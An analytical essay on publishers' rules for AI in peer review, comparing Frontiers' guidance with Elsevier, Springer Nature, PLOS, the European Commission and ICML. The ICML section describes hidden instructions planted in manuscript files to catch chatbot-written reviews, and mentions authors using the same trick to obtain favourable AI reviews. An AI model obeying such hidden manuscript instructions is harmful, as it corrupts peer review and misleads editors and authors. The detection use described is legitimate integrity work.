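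The case for having COPE set shared rules is the most convincing part of the argument. A reviewer may work for five journals in a year, and she can't be expected to remember five sets of AI rules. But a uniform ban would end the confusion too, so wanting shared rules doesn't determine what they should contain. COPE also can't write one rule that suits every tool and field. It could more easily define a few terms, such as "language editing" and "secure tool", and let journals decide which uses to allow. The draft standard on authors' disclosure, which came out of the same Vancouver conference that Vicario mentions, doesn't settle what reviewers may do.

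The shared rules would also have to resolve a tension in Frontiers' position. In the whitepaper, Frontiers regrets that reviewers use AI mostly for surface tasks and wants them to apply it to methods and analysis. But Vicario lists largely surface tasks as suitable uses (summaries, language and structure) and says AI can't replace judgement on scientific rigour. The two positions are compatible if AI may point out a possible statistical error and the reviewer decides whether it is real. Reviewers would need that spelled out, preferably with examples.

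### Objections to permitting AI in review

Some researchers fear that reviewers will stop thinking for themselves. One of IOP's respondents used the phrase "use it or lose it", and another expected innovative ideas to fare badly if AI largely replaced human referees. Vicario replies that reviewers remain fully responsible for their reports. This lets an editor hold someone accountable, but a tired reviewer can still accept responsibility for an AI answer she has barely checked.

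IOP Publishing also argues that consumer chatbots aren't capable of high-level logical reasoning. That no longer describes the best models well, but the worry about human judgement still applies to them, because reviewers may become less careful when a tool is usually right. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) covers the reviewer policies of 111 conferences and journals and compares AI reviews with human ones. It concludes that people should keep authority over consequential decisions.

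Confidentiality is a more immediate problem. In IOP's survey, 46 respondents, or 13% of the sample, used AI to digest or summarize a manuscript. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* says they uploaded entire manuscripts to chatbots, but the survey option didn't specify how much text they had shared. The usual solution is a secure tool, which protects the manuscript but doesn't give authors a choice. In the same survey, 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on their paper, and 42% if a reviewer used it only to augment one. Journals could ask authors at submission whether they accept AI-assisted review, and show reviewers the answer.

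AI could also create more work for the volunteers it is meant to help. Vicario cites an earlier IOP survey of over 3,000 researchers that found growing fatigue among reviewers. Ng and colleagues found that 62.7% of respondents expected chatbots to reduce the workload, but 79.0% expected a risk of errors, which someone would have to find. If an AI assistant lists 12 possible problems and each takes five minutes to check, the reviewer spends an hour on them before adding her own comments.

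A commenter under Vicario's article argued that journals should run any useful AI review themselves before asking volunteers for help. Leaving it to each reviewer duplicates the work and makes the process harder to govern. Another commenter suggested sending reviewers a secure AI report along with the manuscript. AAAI's pilot shows that a journal or conference can produce such reports on a large scale. Frontiers could release the report only when the interactive stage opens, to stop both reviewers from overlooking the same mistakes as the AI.

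The most radical critics want to keep AI out of intellectual work altogether. If AI writes the papers, reviews them and reads them, one commenter asked Vicario, "what do we need people for?" An IOP respondent refused to submit to or review for any journal that allows language models anywhere in peer review. Another said that authors can get an AI's opinion themselves, and that they submit to a journal for a researcher's honest view.

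This last point holds even if AI reviews become very accurate, because authors may want criticism from people who will use, test or build on their work. It is a good reason to keep two human reviewers and a human editor, but a much weaker reason to stop one of those reviewers from using AI to find an arithmetic error, since missing the error would harm authors and readers. A total ban would also be hard to apply because the line between intellectual work and language editing is blurred.

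### Frontiers' commercial interest

Frontiers would benefit from many of the changes it recommends. Faster reviews would let it handle more papers and collect its publication fees sooner. Reviewers are also scarce, and they could accept more invitations if a tool made each review quicker. Frontiers could gain all of this without the reviews getting better, so time saved is a poor measure of whether AI is helping.

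The company also has its own tools to promote. In her foreword to the whitepaper, Kamila Markram, Frontiers' chief executive and co-founder, credits AIRA with quality checks that human effort alone couldn't perform at scale. If COPE required secure, auditable AI tools for reviewers, Frontiers could offer the closed system it already has, while a small society journal would have to buy one. A shared rule could therefore strengthen large publishers unless it also let journals use approved outside tools.

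Readers of Vicario's article could see that she works for Frontiers and has helped develop its AI-powered tools. But she doesn't mention that Frontiers lets reviewers use only its own assistant on a manuscript. That fact would have helped readers judge her case for permitting AI.

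## How the guidance compares with the rules of other publishers and public bodies

Vicario complains that reviewers face different rules at every journal. This is easy to test, because several large publishers rewrote their rules after the April release. Elsevier updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026. *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, published on 10 September, announced a framework that sorts uses of AI by risk. PLOS, a non-profit open-access publisher, changed its rules after May. On 2 December, Daniel Routledge and the staff editors of *PLOS Medicine* published an editorial about the changes, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Commission published the fourth version of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) in October.

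The publishers agree on the basics. They all hold people responsible for the text and treat manuscripts as confidential. None accepts AI as an author, and Manusights' *PLOS ONE's AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, reports no exception among 49 policies. The differences are in everyday details:

| Question | Frontiers | Elsevier | Springer Nature | PLOS | European Commission |
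|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must authors disclose, and where? | Tool, version, model and source, in the acknowledgements and sometimes the methods | Tool, purpose and oversight, in a declaration before the references. Research use goes in the methods | AI use, in a declaration at the end. Research use also goes in the methods | Tools, what they affected and how authors checked them, in the methods, acknowledgements or figure legend | Disclosure in principle. Journal rules take precedence |
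| Is language editing exempt? | No | Only basic grammar, spelling and punctuation | No | Yes | Journal rules take precedence |
| May authors use AI images? | Yes, if acknowledged | Diagrams and some charts, but not primary research images | Generally no | Yes, if disclosed in the legend and not misleading | Journal rules take precedence |
| May reviewers use external tools? | Not on manuscripts or reports | A private tool, without manuscript content | A secure or institution-approved tool, perhaps with some manuscript content | On their own comments, if these reveal nothing unpublished | Confidentiality is "non-negotiable" |
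| What may editors do? | Use AIRA Review Guide only | Polish decision letters with a private tool | Use AI within the same risk levels | Polish their own comments and disclose it | Not written for editors |
| Rule or advice? | Rules, plus the playbook as advice | Rules | Rules, plus guidance | Rules | Advice |

Manusights' *PLOS Medicine AI Policy* describes PLOS's new rules in more detail. However, it lists Frontiers as banning AI images, although Frontiers' policy asks authors to acknowledge visual content that AI produced. Its account of PLOS is much more specific and mostly fits the earlier version of PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice*, but authors should still read PLOS's own page before submitting.

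The European Commission's guidelines are for researchers, research organisations and funders. The Commission asks them to consider whether AI is the right tool at all, and it holds institutions accountable as well as researchers. Frontiers' accountability principle requires only that a human answer for the result. In the study of 312 clinic patients, institutional accountability gives the hospital a reason to provide a secure tool and a statistician. The Commission also warns about proprietary tools and concentrated ownership, which publishers' rules mostly don't cover. Even if a researcher discloses everything correctly, the owner of the model her analysis depends on can withdraw it.

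### Putting a manuscript into a secure tool

For reviewers, the most important difference is whether they may put any part of a manuscript into an AI tool outside the publisher. Elsevier and PLOS forbid it. Elsevier's ban includes tools that promise privacy, because the upload still shares unpublished research with a third party. Springer Nature's more flexible *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* lets reviewers use secure or institution-approved tools and says that "limited use of manuscript content may be acceptable", depending on a tool's data policies and settings.

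Springer Nature's rule is close to what Vicario proposed in June, much closer than Frontiers' own rule is. It tells reviewers to confirm the tool's data policies and follow their institution's guidance, but it doesn't define "limited" or name any approved tools, so busy volunteers are left to interpret a contract. It also says that confidentiality obligations "remain unchanged". That could easily mislead reviewers who remember an older Springer Nature instruction, described by the higher education site Academic Jobs, not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools at all. They might conclude that it still applies.

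Publishers allow themselves more use of outside tools than they allow reviewers. In May, PLOS reserved the right to upload unpublished submissions to web-based tools for its own checks, and to share them with outside companies and research groups. A publisher can vet a contract more reliably than its reviewers can, but banning reviewers from uploading a manuscript doesn't necessarily keep it out of every outside system.

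Uploading a manuscript to an AI detector to check whether its author broke the rules on AI may also break those rules. Springer Nature warns that some institutional versions of these detectors keep uploaded text and train on it. BJPS (2026), a philosophy of science journal, tells referees and editors never to share a manuscript with AI, including the detector Pangram.

### Springer Nature's three levels

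Springer Nature's framework is the closest alternative to Frontiers' four permission-to-proceed checks. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a summary from August, sets out three levels for authors, reviewers and editors:

- *Green* uses, such as polishing language or translating a reviewer's comments, are permitted.
- *Amber* uses, such as recommending a statistical test or comparing results with earlier studies, need human checking and disclosure.
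- *Red* uses, such as inventing data or handing a peer review over to a language model, are forbidden.

Springer Nature's examples are helpful because Frontiers doesn't define its "low-impact" tasks, but some of the classifications are doubtful. Data cleaning is green, although a script that drops every clinic patient whose age is blank could change the study's main result without anyone noticing. Springer Nature says that green uses should be reversible and verifiable, so a script that nobody can check shouldn't count. A researcher who only looks for her task in the list will miss that condition, while Frontiers' verification check would make her think about it.

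Other boundaries are hard to apply. Comparing methodological options is green and suggesting a method is amber, but a chatbot may do both in one answer. The rules on AI-generated conclusions are also inconsistent. Springer Nature's announcement prohibits them, whereas the framework's red example covers conclusions that authors present as their own, so an author who openly reports a conclusion suggested by AI can't tell whether that is allowed.

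### Editing and images

Springer Nature and PLOS have swapped positions on language editing. In March 2026, Springer didn't require authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing, according to *Springer AI Guidelines*, a summary by the editing company Enago. Springer Nature now asks authors to declare it. In May, PLOS required authors to report AI tools' contributions to an article's contents, with no exception for language editing. It now exempts spelling, grammar and rephrasing for clarity, and recommends disclosing translation but doesn't strictly require it.

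Elsevier's rules are somewhere in between. Authors must declare substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organisation of a passage, but not basic corrections. They also don't have to declare AI features in specialist assistive technology used only for accessibility. Frontiers could easily adopt that exception, because a dictation tool for someone who can't type has little to do with a paper's reliability.

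Suppose Frontiers rejects the clinic researcher's paper and she sends it elsewhere. At Springer Nature, she moves the sentence about her AI-edited abstract into a declaration at the end. At Elsevier, she checks the tracked changes to see whether the tool restructured her sentences. At PLOS, she can delete the sentence, though keeping it should do no harm, since PLOS promises that disclosures won't affect its decisions. Her AI-use log makes all of this quick. Elsevier also recommends keeping prompts, outputs and evidence of checking, and expects authors to produce documentation if an editor asks.

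Rules on images differ more sharply. Elsevier lets authors use AI for explanatory pictures such as flow charts and schematic illustrations if they name the tool in the caption and in the general declaration. Charts must come directly from the data through a reproducible method. Authors may not use AI to create or alter photographs that serve as evidence, and must use established image software even to change the brightness. Springer Nature allows brightness adjustments that don't obscure the original information, so Elsevier could forbid an edit that Springer Nature accepts.

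Springer Nature is stricter than Frontiers on scientific diagrams because it bars generative AI images, with a few exceptions. That rule would have kept out the 2024 rat figure, but it would also keep out an accurate AI-drawn diagram by a researcher who can't afford an illustrator. Allowing AI-drawn diagrams is fairer to that researcher, but only if someone at the journal checks the labels.

### One reviewer's English

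Suppose a reviewer of the clinic paper writes in her second language. She has finished her report and wants AI to correct two comments:

> The interval in abstract, 1.2 to 8.8, not agree with the table, that gives −0.7 to 10.7.

> The authors must to explain better why they choose this method.

Her university provides an AI assistant under a contract that forbids the provider to keep her text or train models on it.

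*Frontiers* doesn't let her use the university's assistant for either comment, because its ban on external tools covers reviewer reports. She can use AIRA Review Guide for help but has to write the final wording herself.

*Elsevier* lets her use the assistant for the second comment, but the first is a problem because it contains unpublished results. Panda advises reviewers not to share any text, data, figures or findings from the manuscript, which rules out many of the most useful comments in a report. She could replace the numbers with "interval A" and "interval B" and put them back afterwards, but that would still reveal that two intervals disagree, and Elsevier's FAQ forbids uploading "any information" from a manuscript. Read literally, this would stop her from using the assistant to polish almost any specific criticism. She should ask the editor or correct the first comment by hand. If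 she uses the assistant for more than basic spelling and grammar, she names it in her comments to the authors and gives her reason for using it.

*Springer Nature*'s rules are the most permissive. Translating and clarifying reviewer comments is a green use, and a secure tool may be acceptable even for the comment with the numbers. She checks that her university has approved the tool for this purpose, makes the assessment herself and discloses that she used the tool.

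PLOS lets reviewers use AI to copyedit or translate their own comments and declare it in the review form. According to Manusights, they may not upload comments that reveal unpublished content. PLOS's rule is much clearer than Elsevier's wording, although the result is similar.

The Commission's guidelines set out a principle of confidentiality and refer referees to the journal's rules. BJPS bars referees from using AI to formulate a report, and they would be unwise to assume that they may still use it to polish one.

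Publishers therefore treat the same two comments differently. Elsevier and PLOS protect the authors' results but leave a second-language reviewer without help where precision matters most. Springer Nature's rule serves her better if the contract is as good as her university thinks. Frontiers could keep its confidentiality rule as strict as it is and still solve much of her problem by letting her paste AIRA's corrections of her own sentences into the report.

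### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on reviewers' use of language models in 2026. Under Policy A, reviewers couldn't use them. Under Policy B, reviewers could use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors could require Policy A for their own papers if they were willing to review under it too.

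Unlike the publishers' rules, this gave authors a say. It also stopped people from demanding AI-free reviews of their own work while using AI to review other people's.

The organisers then tested whether reviewers kept to Policy A. They hid instructions in the manuscript files that would leave a recognisable trace in a review if the reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and copied its answer. People checked the flagged reviews by hand. In March 2026 the programme chairs announced that they had found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers connected to those reviewers. It also removed reviewers from the pool if more than half of their reviews were flagged.

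This method gives much better evidence than writing style does, because a second-language reviewer may well write predictable sentences but is extremely unlikely to produce the planted wording by chance. It misses anyone who pastes in only part of the text, removes the trace or rewrites the answer, so it probably undercounted the breaches. It also can't measure the quality of the reviews, but the organisers were punishing people for breaking an agreement, not for writing bad reviews.

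The result weakens the argument that people will be open about using AI if they are allowed to use it. Reviewers who wanted to use AI could have asked for Policy B, but hundreds still broke Policy A. Some may have forgotten which policy applied to them, or not cared. Offering a choice may well have reduced hidden use compared with a total ban, but the number of breaches can't show that.

Frontiers could copy the choice more easily than the penalty. ICML could punish reviewers by rejecting their papers because many of them had papers under consideration, though this also punished co-authors who had done nothing wrong. Frontiers reviewers usually have no paper under consideration. The company could stop inviting reviewers who break the rules, but it already has trouble finding reviewers. It would also have to tell authors that it was adding hidden instructions to their files, since dishonest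 authors use the same trick to get favourable AI reviews.

### Was Frontiers first?

In April, Frontiers called its guidance the first framework to offer "clear, operational routes forward for AI use in every publishing role", meaning researchers, editors and reviewers. Frontiers is claiming both that the guidance covers all three roles and that it gives people practical steps.

The claim about coverage is wrong. The AI policy of JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital health journals, cites a 2023 article from its own journal, *Best Practices for Using AI Tools as an Author, Peer Reviewer, or Editor*. In October 2023, *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues) also addressed authors, reviewers and editors, on behalf of bioethics and humanities journals. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* contained principles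 for the same three groups by early 2026.

Some of these earlier texts set out specific steps or permissions. Under ICMJE's rules, reviewers follow the journal's policy or ask for permission before using AI. Under ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, editors should ask authors about their AI use and watch for incomplete answers. It also allows editors and reviewers to upload a manuscript to a system that can't assure confidentiality if the authors explicitly agree. By January 2026, IOP Publishing let reviewers use generative AI to correct grammar, improve structure and translate a finished review, provided they disclosed it. For a reviewer who needs help with English, this is more useful than anything in the playbook.

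Frontiers has a better case on practical detail. *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*, Hoch's September 2025 article on PLOS's blog, described "tight reins" on AI in reviewing, with many journals forbidding uploads. Frontiers instead supplied go or no-go checks, prompts to copy and log templates, and none of the earlier texts seems to combine all of these. But it built most of that material for researchers, and told reviewers and editors to apply the same four checks. Frontiers can therefore defend the claim that its guide is unusually practical only where researchers are concerned.

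### COPE, STM and the guidance's influence

In 2026, neither COPE nor STM, the publishers' association, appears to have issued the shared rules for AI in peer review that Vicario wanted. The closest documents are STM's September 2025 classification of AI uses in manuscript preparation, which JMIR Publications cites, and the draft disclosure standard that COPE supported in July 2026, but both cover authors' work. ICMJE's rules apply to reviewers at many medical journals, but they mostly refer reviewers to each journal's own policy.

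Publishers have therefore set different rules. This may be useful for a while, because nobody yet knows which rule works best, and the results of Springer Nature's policy on secure tools could be compared with those of Elsevier's ban. The comparison would be informative only if the publishers counted breaches, declared uses and complaints in the same way.

There is little sign that Frontiers' guidance shaped the rules of these other publishers and public bodies. Springer Nature's guidance doesn't mention Frontiers, the playbook or BE WISE. Like Frontiers, Springer Nature prefers to judge how people use AI rather than ask only whether they used it, and its announcement also promises practical guidance for authors, reviewers and editors. But a risk-based approach is a fairly obvious response to the same problem, so similar wording isn't evidence of borrowing. Universities and libraries may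 have adapted the playbook for their own courses, as its licence allows, but this could be hard to see from outside.
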